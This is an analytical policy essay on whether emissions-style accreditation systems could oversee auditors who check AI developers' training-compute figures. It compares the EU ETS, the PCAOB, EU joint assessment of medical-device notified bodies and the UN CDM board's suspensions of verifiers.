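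Fathom, which supports the bill, argues that lawmakers can't write perfect rules for a field that changes this quickly. It favours competing verifiers who can improve their methods and are held accountable for real-world outcomes. The threat of revocation discourages them from competing by being lenient. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could keep its clients happy for years before anything exposed it. The plan therefore depends on the Under Secretary reading the reports critically and finding weak work early.

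Congress's audit agency, the GAO, would report to it every year on the market for IVOs and their independence, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties in this area, and the summary names the Illinois law among the laws the bill targets.

Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework. The auditor would need relevant experience and no financial ties to the developer, but would not need a licence or an official's approval. The lead auditor would sign the report, and the developer would publish a redacted copy, so outsiders could criticise the method.

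Compute plays a small part in these checks. The bill covers only developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The Under Secretary would review that threshold every two years and could raise it but not lower it. Both kinds of audit are about managing risk, and developers must give their owners, addresses and contacts in the yearly registration statement, but no compute figure. A developer that counted 9 × 10^25 operations instead of the true 1.1 × 10^26 would conclude that it needed neither a licensed verifier nor a yearly auditor. It might therefore never hire the people best placed to find the mistake.

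## Could the emissions system accredit compute auditors?

Suppose engineers in Lyon start a firm, Veyrac, to check AI developers' statements of training compute. Hollin, the developer whose estimate was just under 10^25 FLOP, would be an obvious client. In the EU ETS, a new verification firm proves its competence to its NAB, which in France is COFRAC.

The idea that COFRAC could do the same for Veyrac combines the claims that EU law allows it, that the existing NABs and EA could do the work well, and that a country outside the system could copy the design. The text of Regulation 765/2008 settles most of the legal question, and the United Kingdom provides some evidence on whether the design can be copied. The claim that the NABs and EA could do the work well rests mainly on inference, because compute auditing isn't yet an established activity that a NAB could have assessed.

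### What the law allows and what a country could copy

Article 3 of the Regulation covers accreditation for any kind of conformity assessment, compulsory or voluntary, and contains no list of subjects. Veyrac would count as a conformity assessment body if it checked Hollin's figure against specified requirements, such as the Commission's guidelines on estimating compute. COFRAC could assess Veyrac against ISO/IEC 17029, the general standard for verifiers. EA wants the revised Regulation to keep the wide scope of Article 3.

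Veyrac might still find nobody to accredit it. Article 5 requires a NAB to evaluate a firm that asks, but under Article 8 each NAB identifies the activities it is competent to accredit. COFRAC could reply that compute isn't one of them. Veyrac could then apply abroad under Article 7, but only if some other NAB offered the service.

A compute auditor's certificate would also have less legal effect than an emissions verifier's. No EU law requires Hollin to hire an auditor. Article 11 obliges "national authorities" to accept the work of accredited firms, but the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises Hollin. As worded, the article therefore doesn't oblige the AI Office to accept Veyrac's opinion. EU law already permits voluntary accreditation, but a system like the EU ETS would need new legislation.

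A country outside the EU could pass such legislation too. The United Kingdom has already copied the lower layers for emissions verifiers. Peer evaluation is harder to copy because it needs accreditors in other countries that do the same work. If the United States accredited compute auditors before any other country did, its accreditor would have no experienced peers to evaluate it.

### The argument in six premises

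For the NABs and EA to do this work well, six things would have to be true. The list is a reconstruction of what emissions accreditation depends on, not an argument that EA or anyone else has put forward:

1. There is an agreed rule for measuring training compute, so that an accreditor can tell a good audit from a bad one.
2. Auditors carry out enough audits for accreditors to watch.
3. Accreditors can find assessors who understand large training runs and have no ties to developers.
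4. Enough NABs have this skill to evaluate one another.
5. Assessors and peer evaluators can be present without exposing trade or security secrets.
6. A regulator compares the reports and tells the accreditor when an auditor has failed.

The counts and legal rules used to test these premises come from published sources. The predictions about how auditors, accreditors and developers would behave are inferences from the emissions system.

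### A rule for measuring compute

An assessor who observes an emissions verifier at work knows how a plant should calibrate its weighbridge. COFRAC's assessors would also have a standard for testing Veyrac's staff on compute, because the Commission's guidelines give two methods for calculating it and a tolerance of 30%.

The formulas give accurate results only if the figures entered are accurate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews existing compute rules and finds that none has an independent technical way to verify a reported figure or confirm that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run. Developers might also get around a threshold through distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, or by spreading a run across reporting boundaries. COFRAC could establish that Veyrac applies the formulas correctly, but neither would have an agreed way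 to show that Hollin's other 40,000 chips played no part in the run.

Estimates made without a developer's records are too rough to replace those records. The research group Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, but the true figure was below it, at 7.9 × 10^24.

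The deadline for a developer to produce its figure is also unsettled. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss requiring notification when a developer commits resources to a training run, before training starts. They call for more clarity about how certain it must be that the model will exceed the threshold. A figure given at that stage is a forecast, so checking it would be validation rather than verification, and COFRAC would have to assess Veyrac for both.

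Accreditation can still be useful despite these problems, because an accreditor judges whether a firm follows a sound method, and people can agree on a method before it is perfect. The AI Act provides a way to reach that agreement through harmonised standards. According to EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models*, a reprint of the Act, developers that comply with a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the duties it covers. A European standard for counting compute could therefore have legal force.

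Accreditors could also test auditors directly. Article 32 of Regulation 765/2008 allows the EU to fund proficiency tests, in which several firms measure the same thing and compare their results. A public supercomputing centre could train a model, record every operation, remove some of the records and ask each auditor to find the gap. A similar test would be hard to arrange at a working cement plant. COFRAC would learn more about Veyrac from the supercomputer test than from well-written procedures, although the test couldn't reproduce a developer's efforts to hide a run.

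The rule would also have to define a material error. A flat 30% limit is too lenient for Hollin, whose duties could change with an error of about 3%, and needlessly strict for a developer that has already reported ten times the threshold. It would make more sense to treat any error as material if it could move a model across the threshold. The AVR already defines a material misstatement in a similar way.

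At present, then, there is an adequate rule for the arithmetic but none for deciding whether a report is complete.

### Enough audits to watch

Few companies would need a compute audit. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models, from 12 developers, that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Seven of the developers are American, three are Chinese and one, Aramco, is Saudi. Only Mistral is based in the EU. At the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law and the FRONTIER Act, the list has numerical estimates for only two developers, Anthropic and xAI.

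The list stops in mid-2025, and Epoch couldn't rule out another 22 models, so the current numbers are probably higher, though unlikely to be far higher. The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

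Accreditors would have few compute audits to observe, but they could observe a much larger share of them than of emissions verifications. Suppose ten developers each have one audit a year, four firms share the work, and accreditors observe one audit by each firm. The table compares this with the EU ETS, using the European Commission's figures for 2024 and assuming accreditors observe one verification by each verifier.

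| | Compute audits (hypothetical) | EU ETS installations (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | 10 | 8,704 |
| Auditors or verifiers | 4 | 94 |
| Reports per auditor or verifier | 2.5 | 93 |
| Watched each year, at one per firm | 4 | 94 |
| Share watched | 40% | 1.1% |

The emissions figure is approximate, because the count of verifiers leaves out Italy and NABs witness large firms' work more than once a year. But even three witnessed verifications per firm would come to only 3.2%. If all 94 visits went to different plants that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year, they would cover 17% of the 567 plants of that size.

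The 40% figure somewhat overstates how much accreditors would see. An assessor can follow a verifier around a cement plant for a whole visit, but a compute audit would involve months of logs, and the assessor would see only part of the work. The share would also fall if the law required an audit for each new model instead of each developer. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Given Epoch's count of 33 in mid-2025, that implies very roughly 20 to 78 new models a year. If accreditors watched four audits a year, they would see between 5% and 20% of them, which is still well above the share of emissions verifications they watch.

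The number of audits also depends on the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

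### The drawbacks of a small market

An auditor with 2.5 clients would find it hard to resist pressure from any of them. If every client paid the same, losing one would cost the firm 40% of its income from compute audits, while an average emissions verifier would lose about 1%.

Accreditors would also watch 40% of audits, because with one watched audit per auditor, both percentages equal the number of auditors divided by the number of audits. If more auditors entered the market, accreditors would see a larger share of the work, but each auditor would depend more on each client. Accreditors could avoid this trade-off by watching two audits per auditor, which would raise the share to 80% without changing anyone's income, although the auditors would probably have to pay for the extra visits.

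Bad compute auditors would also be harder to identify because each auditor would sign so few reports. Suppose a weak auditor misses a material error in one report out of ten. An emissions verifier with that error rate would sign about nine bad reports a year, enough for a regulator to notice a pattern. A compute auditor would sign only 12 or 13 reports in a five-year accreditation cycle, with roughly a one-in-four chance that none of them would be bad. If one was, the accreditor couldn't easily tell whether the cause was incompetence or bad luck.

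Suspending an auditor would also be difficult, because the other three firms would have to take on its clients, and some might have a conflict of interest from having already advised the same developer. The accreditor may prefer to ask for better training instead. NABs face a milder version of this problem in countries with few emissions verifiers, because a cement plant there can try to hire one from abroad. An AI developer wouldn't have that option with only four auditors in the world.

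There would be enough audits for accreditors to observe, but too few to keep auditors independent of their clients or to learn much from the auditors' records.

### Assessors without ties to developers

An emissions assessment team must include someone who knows how plants monitor their emissions. An equivalent rule for compute would require someone who understands how a developer schedules jobs on thousands of chips and records the results.

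Most people with that experience got it at one of the dozen or so companies that Veyrac would audit. They may own shares in a former employer, hope to work there again or have signed agreements not to discuss its methods. Keeping them away from audits of their former employer wouldn't be enough, because a former OpenAI engineer who watched an audit of Mistral would see a competitor's records. A workable rule would have to bar assessors from owning shares in any developer, and perhaps from joining one for a year or two afterwards. Few engineers would accept those restrictions on a public body's salary.

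However, an assessor's task is to judge whether Veyrac's staff ask for the right records and notice when some are missing, which doesn't require having trained a frontier model. People who run university clusters or national supercomputing centres know how job schedules and chip logs work, and many have never worked for a developer. COFRAC could pair one of them with an experienced lead assessor, as NABs already do when they add a technical expert to an emissions team. The expert might not recognise every trick in a new training method, but could learn from the proficiency tests.

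Keeping such people is a harder problem. If each of the four auditors needed ten days of an expert's time a year for office visits, file reviews and witnessing, the whole market would need only 40 days. An NAB could not employ a full-time specialist for that, so it would have to hire consultants for a few weeks a year. They would earn the rest of their income elsewhere, quite possibly from AI companies.

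One or two NABs could probably find suitable assessors if they paid well and checked carefully for conflicts of interest. It is much less likely that all 27 NABs that have signed EA's agreement for verification could do so.

### Peers with the same skill

Not every country would need its own compute assessors, because governments and auditors can turn to another country's NAB. One well-staffed NAB could accredit compute auditors for the whole EU. That would make the best use of scarce experts, but the NAB would have no peers who understood the work.

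Having two or three NABs would be only a slight improvement. With two, each would always evaluate the other, so the risk of mutual leniency would be greatest. With three, each NAB could alternate between specialists from the other two, which would satisfy EA's preference for changing the team between evaluations. But the same three or so people would still evaluate one another for as long as they held their jobs.

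EA might not notice if a NAB knew too little about AI. NABs sign EA's agreement for validation and verification as a whole, so a NAB that had passed peer evaluation based on its emissions work could probably start accrediting compute auditors without a separate evaluation. If lawmakers also repeated CBAM's temporary exemption from peer evaluation, other countries would have to accept certificates from a NAB whose knowledge of AI nobody had examined.

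Generalists could still do much of the job. They don't need to know anything about chips to check whether COFRAC keeps its decision-makers separate from its assessors, follows up complaints and refuses weak applicants. EA could also ask a supercomputing expert or someone from the AI Office to advise the team. But Article 2 defines peer evaluation as assessment by other NABs, so an outside expert could supplement the peers but not replace them.

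EA wants NABs everywhere to develop expertise in AI. This is sensible for AI management systems, where thousands of companies might want a certificate, but training specialists in every NAB would be wasteful for a market of four compute auditors. Without those specialists, peer evaluators could vouch for how a NAB runs its accreditation but not for its judgment of compute audits.

### Watching an audit without exposing secrets

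An assessor who watches an emissions verifier at work usually sees plant secrets of modest value. A compute auditor's working papers would show how large Hollin's model is, how much data it used, how efficiently its chips ran and what else the company was training. A competitor could learn from all of this. Details of how the data centre works could also help someone break in and steal the model.

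Each layer of oversight adds people. Veyrac might send four auditors. COFRAC would send an assessor and a technical expert to watch them, and EA might later send an evaluator to look at COFRAC's files. Hollin chose Veyrac but not COFRAC or EA.

NABs already have to keep what they learn confidential, and the AI Act protects trade secrets that developers hand over under its rules on general-purpose models, according to EdLaw. But an assessor who watched a voluntary audit would see the developer's records for a different purpose, so lawmakers would probably have to extend the Act's protection to cover them.

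Developers could reasonably reply that a duty of confidentiality only allows them to punish a leak after it happens, when a rival may already have the information. The nationality of the assessors could be an even bigger obstacle. Ten of the 12 developers on Epoch's list are American or Chinese, and both governments treat advanced AI as a matter of national security. Neither is likely to welcome repeated visits by foreign officials to its companies' data centres, however carefully EA has chosen the officials.

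Part of the answer may come from the emissions system, where EA's evaluators don't normally go to the plant. An EA evaluator reviewing COFRAC could likewise work from files in which Veyrac had replaced the model's details with codes. COFRAC's assessor could read the originals in a secure room at Hollin's premises, on a computer with no network connection, and leave without copies.

EA deletes firms' names from evaluation reports, but this would protect firms less in compute auditing than it does now. Readers currently have little chance of guessing which firm a remark refers to, because the system has 35,000 accreditations. An informed reader could often identify the firm if there were only four auditors and ten developers.

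When Hollin conceals records, the assessor can judge less of Veyrac's work. If Hollin shows only the records of the reported run, the assessor can check whether Veyrac counted the tokens and parameters correctly, but not whether it looked properly for unreported work. That second check requires knowing what Hollin's other chips were doing, which is what Hollin most wants to keep private. Practice audits on a public supercomputer would avoid this conflict and show whether Veyrac's auditors are capable, but not how they work when a real client is in a hurry.

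Ordinary trade secrets are therefore manageable, though protecting them would somewhat reduce the quality of witnessing. Security secrets would be harder to manage. If governments required security clearance, most assessors would have to come from the developer's own country, leaving even fewer people to choose from. Peer evaluation across borders would then be nearly impossible for the most important audits.

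### A regulator that compares reports

Europe already has a regulator, the AI Office, which is independent of COFRAC. At ten reports a year, it could read every one closely. Having a single office check the reports would also avoid the uneven checking in the EU ETS.

However, the AI Office would have less to compare the reports with. According to the European Commission, authorities in 18 countries cross-checked at least some installations' emissions reports against other data for 2024, and 18 countries reported on-site inspections. An emissions regulator can also ask why one cement plant reports much less carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker than its neighbours. Frontier models differ so much in design that a low figure might mean an error, an omission or efficient engineering.

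Independent estimates could help a little. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. If a company reported almost no training while using a vast number of chips, the AI Office would have reason to ask questions.

But a company's total compute can't reveal an error in one run. If all of Hollin's 50,000 chips worked for a year at 40% of their maximum, they would perform about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The run Hollin reported, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, is 1.5% of that. Even an excellent outside estimate of the total would be too imprecise to show whether the run had instead used slightly more than 10^25.

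The accreditor might also wait a long time for a complaint about an auditor. In 2024, emissions regulators reported 50 non-conformities by verifiers to NABs, or about one for every 174 installations. At the same rate, ten compute audits a year would produce one complaint every 17 years. Compute audits are newer and harder, so the real rate would surely be higher, but the accreditor couldn't rely on complaints alone to find a weak auditor.

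The AI Office could make up for this by demanding an auditor's working papers even when nothing seems wrong, and redoing a few of the calculations each year. Lawmakers would also have to require the Office to tell the NAB what it found, and require the NAB to respond by a deadline, as the AVR does for emissions. With those changes, this premise is the easiest of the six to satisfy in the EU. The FRONTIER Act would give the United States a regulator too, but wouldn't require developers to send it a compute figure.

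### How long a new scope would take

CBAM is the best recent guide to how quickly the system can take on new work. The first known accreditation, which CTI华测检测 announced in September 2026, came about 40 months after the CBAM law. The Commission took 30 of those months to adopt the detailed accreditation rules, a delay that was partly deliberate, and the NABs and verifiers needed ten more.

If the EU adopted a law on compute audits in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, the first auditor would receive its certificate in May 2030. Epoch AI's median projection is that more than 200 models will have been trained with over 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030. The projection assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, this compute would grow about 160-fold in the 40 months before the first certificate, and more than threefold in the ten months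 that the NABs and verifiers needed.

Changes in how developers train models could make an auditor's skills obsolete. Larger runs wouldn't, because the same formulas would still apply. An auditor trained to count the compute used in one long run would have been poorly prepared when developers began to use large amounts of synthetic data, and the next change could come while the Commission was still drafting its rules. Methods for measuring emissions from cement and steel change far more slowly.

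A compute scope could be faster than CBAM in some respects. It would need one set of competence criteria instead of the 11 scopes that the European Union created for CBAM. Auditors might also be able to update their methods between assessments. DAkkS granted TÜV SÜD a "flexible" CBAM accreditation that lets it adapt its geographical coverage, according to Pollution Online, and a NAB might similarly let a proven compute auditor adopt a new counting method without applying again.

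In other respects it would be slower, because compute auditing lacks the experienced verifiers and settled measuring methods that CBAM inherited. A delay of three to four years is a reasonable guess, but it could easily be longer if the measuring rule proved controversial. By then, companies covered by the White House accord and the Illinois law would have been using unaccredited AI auditors for years.

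The EU could reduce the harm from the wait by adopting default values, as CBAM does for unverified emissions. The AI Office could presume that any model with an unverified figure near 10^25 FLOP is above the threshold. Hollin would then have a good reason to pay for an audit as soon as one was available. A developer far above the threshold would not, because no honest audit could change its duties. If the EU needed that developer's compute audited for some other purpose, it would still have to make the audit compulsory.

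### Which layers would transfer

The table gives a judgment on each layer at present numbers. A layer fails if ordinary amendments to the rules wouldn't make it work.

| Layer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to accredit | Transfers | Regulation 765/2008 covers any conformity assessment |
| General standard for verifiers | Transfers | ISO/IEC 17029 applies to claims in any field |
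| NAB's independence from auditors and the regulator | Transfers | The AI Office and the NABs are already separate |
| Measuring rule | Needs change | No agreed method shows that a report is complete |
| Office visits and file reviews | Need change | Assessors would have to read files in secure rooms |
| Witnessing | Needs change | Assessors could watch a large share of audits but see less of each one |
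| Suspension and withdrawal | Need change | Developers would need a replacement auditor |
| Feedback from the regulator | Needs change | The AI Office has no duty to report auditors' failures to a NAB |
| Mutual recognition | Needs change | The present duty binds national authorities, not the AI Office |
| Peer evaluation of a NAB's management | Transfers | Generalists can judge independence, procedures and complaints |
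| Peer evaluation of a NAB's compute expertise | Fails | Two or three NABs would keep evaluating one another |
| Cross-border witnessing of security-sensitive audits | Fails | Governments are unlikely to admit foreign assessors |

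## Other ways to oversee auditors

A NAB that accredited compute auditors would have almost no peers able to evaluate its work. Some other ways of overseeing auditors need fewer such peers. In the United States, private accreditors compete for customers, and a public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The EU sends joint teams of national and EU experts to assess the bodies that approve medical devices. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, one international board accredited the firms that checked emission-cutting projects in developing countries.

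| System | Who admits auditors | Who checks that body | After a failure | With few clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing US accreditors | Any accreditor the auditor chooses | Other accreditors | The auditor can lose its certificate but apply to a rival | Rivals divide the few experts between them |
| US audit inspector | The inspector registers firms | A federal agency | Published findings, fines or a ban | It can inspect every large firm yearly but can hardly ban one |
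| EU joint assessment | A national authority, after a joint team's visit | Other countries and the Commission | The national authority restricts or ends the body's role | Countries share experts |
| UN carbon-project board | The board, with formal approval by governments | The treaty's governments | The board suspends the firm until it corrects the faults | Suspending one firm delays much of the market |

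### Competing accreditors in the United States

In the US, a laboratory or certification firm can choose between several accreditors, because no law gives one a general monopoly. They include ANAB, which belongs to the American National Standards Institute, and A2LA, an independent non-profit. Customers and government agencies decide whose certificates they accept. Both accreditors undergo peer evaluation for the worldwide arrangement that Global ACI now runs. This check resembles the one on European NABs, but without the legal duties that EU governments have.

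The best argument for this system is speed. ANAB had accredited Schellman to certify AI management systems by January 2025, at least six months before ISO/IEC 42006 set common requirements for such certifiers. CBAM's first known accreditation came about 40 months after its law, though part of that delay was deliberate, and certifying management systems was already familiar work. Even so, a private accreditor can start when its first customer asks, without waiting for legislation. But ANAB had to decide how much a certifier's staff should know about AI before the standard was finished.

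The main weakness is that a firm refused by one accreditor can apply to another. The Sicilian laboratory in the Caracciolo case failed to get accreditation from Italy's NAB, yet it held a certificate from a private American accreditor for years. This doesn't prove the American accreditor was lenient, because the two may have assessed the laboratory at different times or on different points. But a refusal means less when another accreditor is available. A firm can also apply to a competitor if its accreditor withdraws a certificate, and only an alert customer or agency will ask why it moved.

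Competition between accreditors would also work badly in a market of four compute auditors. If ANAB and A2LA accredited two each, both would need their own specialists in large training runs to oversee just two firms, and such specialists are scarce. Each accreditor would also lose half its income from compute if one of its auditors left, but this would be a smaller problem, since both have plenty of other customers and could afford the loss.

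### A public inspector for company auditors

After the collapse of Enron and other companies, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Accounting firms must register with it before they can audit companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB also writes auditing standards, inspects firms and punishes violations, tasks that the EU's emissions system divides among several institutions.

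The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspects firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Six firms qualify for yearly inspection. Four of them, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value.

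The inspectors choose finished audits and examine the evidence behind them. The most serious finding, a "Part I.A" deficiency, means the firm signed its opinion without enough suitable evidence. In 2025 the inspectors reviewed 64 of Deloitte's audits and found such deficiencies in three. The PCAOB (2026) cautions that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. A NAB makes a similar check when it reads an emissions verifier's files, but it reads far fewer and doesn't publish its findings.

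#### What the deficiency rates show

The strongest case for the PCAOB is this public record, which lets anyone compare firms and years. Among inspected Big Four audits, 26% had a Part I.A deficiency in both 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives 2025 rates of 5% each for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The rates for the other two large firms were much higher, at 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton. Across all inspected firms, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB.

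No comparable figures exist for emissions verifiers. The Commission can count the reports regulators rejected, but it can't tell a plant in Ireland which verifiers most often sign reports without enough evidence.

The latest improvement is so large that it has raised doubts about the inspector. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article estimates a one in 14,000 probability that chance explains the Big Four's improvement between 2024 and 2025. It calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year. It also notes that the PCAOB gave all four reports the same date in 2025 but spread their dates over nine weeks in 2026. One possible explanation is that some firms persuaded the board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) above it, to remove findings the inspectors had proposed.

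The article calls this speculation. Its calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but inspectors don't choose audits purely at random, so a change in which audits they picked could also have lowered the rate. The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton show that inspectors were still finding faults, but they don't dispel the suspicion, which concerns favours to the largest firms.

Other evidence is mixed. Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, reports that the PCAOB's staff saw improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a slight rise in findings in a 2025 survey by the international forum of audit regulators. The two cover different firms and countries, so both could be right. Comparing the draft and final inspection reports would settle much of the argument, but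 the law keeps the drafts secret.

#### The PCAOB in 2026

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget. It removed four of the five board members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at EY, one of the firms the board inspects. The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) called the cut a first step in refocusing the board on its core mission. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision.

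Enforcement had already declined. The board took 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Most of the 37 actions came before the previous chair left in July.

Logothetis wants inspectors to use each firm's risk assessments when choosing what to examine. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that this could allow the PCAOB to inspect more audits. The change could also let a firm steer inspectors away from its worst work by rating that work low-risk.

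This dependence on one agency is the PCAOB's best-documented weakness. An inspector with legal powers, experienced staff and a long public record can change direction within a year because the people above it change. Nobody has shown that this affected a particular inspection report, but investors now have to ask whether a rate of 8% reflects the auditors' work or the way the PCAOB inspects it.

#### Secret criticisms and large firms

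The PCAOB publishes deficiencies in individual audits, but under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act it can publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months (PCAOB 2026, report on KPMG). On 1 September 2026, it added such criticisms to two older reports because the firm or firms had missed that deadline. The delay gives firms a good reason to correct faults quickly, but their clients may rely for a year on quality controls that the PCAOB considers defective.

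The PCAOB copes with a concentrated market better than an accreditor could. Listed companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory fee, so it wouldn't lose income if it lost an audit firm. If compute auditors completed ten audits a year, a similar inspector could re-examine all ten. But the PCAOB would be reluctant to ban one of the Big Four, because thousands of companies couldn't easily move to the other three.

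### Joint assessment of medical-device bodies

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with industrial silicone for several years, although a notified body had approved a design with medical-grade silicone. Thousands of women suffered harm. Notified bodies could visit manufacturers without warning, but they had always announced their inspections.

In August 2011, 64 of the 78 notified bodies for medical devices already had accreditation, yet manufacturers and authorities still reported large differences in how thoroughly they worked. If the EU had responded by requiring every notified body to have accreditation, it would have changed the position of only 14 bodies. The EU's general rules also let other countries object to a new notified body, but if the body is accredited they have only two weeks, which is too short to examine it properly.

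The Commission therefore addressed the national authorities that appoint these bodies. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (2013) explains that those authorities used different assessment methods and that new technology was widening the differences. It adds that one authority may not hear about faulty devices that another has found on the market. Accreditation alone solves neither problem. The Commission had also considered having an EU body make the appointments, but that would have cost more, taken longer and probably met resistance from governments.

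Under the 2013 rules, the authority in the applicant's country still decides, but experts from two other countries and the Commission join its assessment and its visit to the applicant. They must write their own report within 45 days. Every other country can read the documents, ask questions and make recommendations. The home authority may reject a recommendation but must give its reasons within two weeks. An appointment lasts up to five years, and the authority must check appointed bodies with more than 100 clients every 12 months and all others every 18 months.

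A joint team examines each applicant before the authority decides, whereas EA's peer evaluators see a few of an accreditor's past decisions. The Commission's expert takes part in the assessment rather than just observing it. If the Commission later doubts a body's competence, it can investigate and ask the country to act, but it can't itself remove the body.

Countries and notified bodies tried joint assessment voluntarily before it became compulsory. The European Commission's *PIP Action Plan* lists 25 such assessments in 23 countries between January 2013 and November 2014. The Commission later concluded that the compulsory ones had helped countries interpret the rules the same way. It was judging its own programme, but the claim is plausible because experts who assess an applicant together have to settle disagreements about a real case.

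The current law, from 2017, keeps the joint teams and gives accreditation a limited role. According to the reprint in MedDeviceGuide's *Notified Bodies*, an applicant can submit an accreditation certificate as evidence about its organisation and quality management. The joint team must still check whether the applicant's staff can assess a device such as a heart valve. This division between accreditation and the joint team's checks would also suit compute auditing.

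The best-documented weakness of joint teams is that they are slow. By 7 December 2020, more than three years after the new law, 50 bodies had applied under it and 18 had been appointed, according to *Overview of NBs at Each Stage of the Process* (2020). Only six of the 50 were newcomers, and the others had been doing similar work for years. Some of the delay came from applicants having to correct faults, as a strict assessment should require, but applicants also have to wait for each authority to finish its part.

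A joint team probably wouldn't have caught PIP either, because it would have visited the notified body rather than the factory. But it might have asked why the body never made unannounced visits to the factory, and such a visit might have uncovered the silicone.

Joint assessment works rather well when there are few applicants. The experts keep their ordinary jobs and join a team when the Commission asks them to, so no country has to employ a full-time specialist to assess one or two firms.

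### The UN board that suspended its largest verifiers

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let wind farms, landfill gas plants and other projects in developing countries earn credits for reducing emissions. Richer countries could count those credits towards their targets under the Kyoto Protocol. Private firms validated each project's plan and later verified its reductions. The CDM Executive Board accredited these firms and also decided whether to register projects and issue credits.

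The treaty's governments formally appointed the firms on the Board's recommendation. According to the CDM Executive Board (2009), the governments also reviewed the Board's work, and the Board had to report to them every year.

#### DNV and SGS

In November 2008 the CDM Executive Board sent a team to the Oslo office of DNV, a Norwegian firm that had validated close to half of all registered projects. The Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV* (2008) describes five failings. DNV hadn't analysed what expertise it needed in each technical area, and it hadn't followed its own plan for internal audits. In a sample of five projects, the team found no evidence that the named expert had contributed to the work. In another check, it found that the person who had approved one verification wasn't qualified to do so.

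The Board heard DNV's defence and suspended the firm with immediate effect. DNV's chief executive accepted that the firm had to improve but called the suspension "a strong reaction", according to River Resource Hub's *UN Suspends Clean Energy Project Auditor*. The Board reinstated DNV in February 2009, less than three months later.

In the next case, the Board noticed that a request about one project didn't match documents that the British arm of SGS, another large verifier, had submitted earlier. SGS had verified almost half of the emission reductions registered worldwide, according to Recharge's *SGS hopes to make quick return to CDM market* (2009). A team visited its office and found six failings. For example, SGS's internal reviewers hadn't caught the inconsistency, and the firm had approved some staff as experts without enough evidence of their experience. The Board suspended SGS on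 11 September 2009 and ended the suspension at a meeting that closed on 4 December, as IISD (2009) reports.

In 2010 the Board suspended TÜV SÜD, a large German firm, after a hearing and an appeal. It also refused to renew the accreditation of South Korea's KEMCO, partly because of staff qualifications, according to Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors*.

#### Why the Board could act

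These suspensions are the strongest argument for a single board. The EU's NABs rarely suspend an emissions verifier, while the CDM Board, within a year, suspended two firms that dominated its market. One likely reason is that the Board saw the firms' work directly. At its September 2009 meeting, it considered 32 requests to review proposed projects. The SGS case started because the people who accredited the firm were also reading its documents, whereas a NAB has to wait for a regulator to pass on what the regulator has noticed.

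The EU's rules for emissions verifiers forbid that combination so that verifiers can safely criticise what the regulator has approved. The Board gave up that separation and gained better information as a result.

The CDM Executive Board could also suspend a dominant firm because suspension didn't stop all of the firm's work. *Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism Forty-Ninth Meeting Report* (2009) allowed SGS to answer questions about requests it had already submitted and keep working under existing contracts, but not to submit new requests to register projects or issue credits. So SGS had to correct its faults before its clients could get new credits, but it didn't have to dismiss its staff or abandon half-finished projects.

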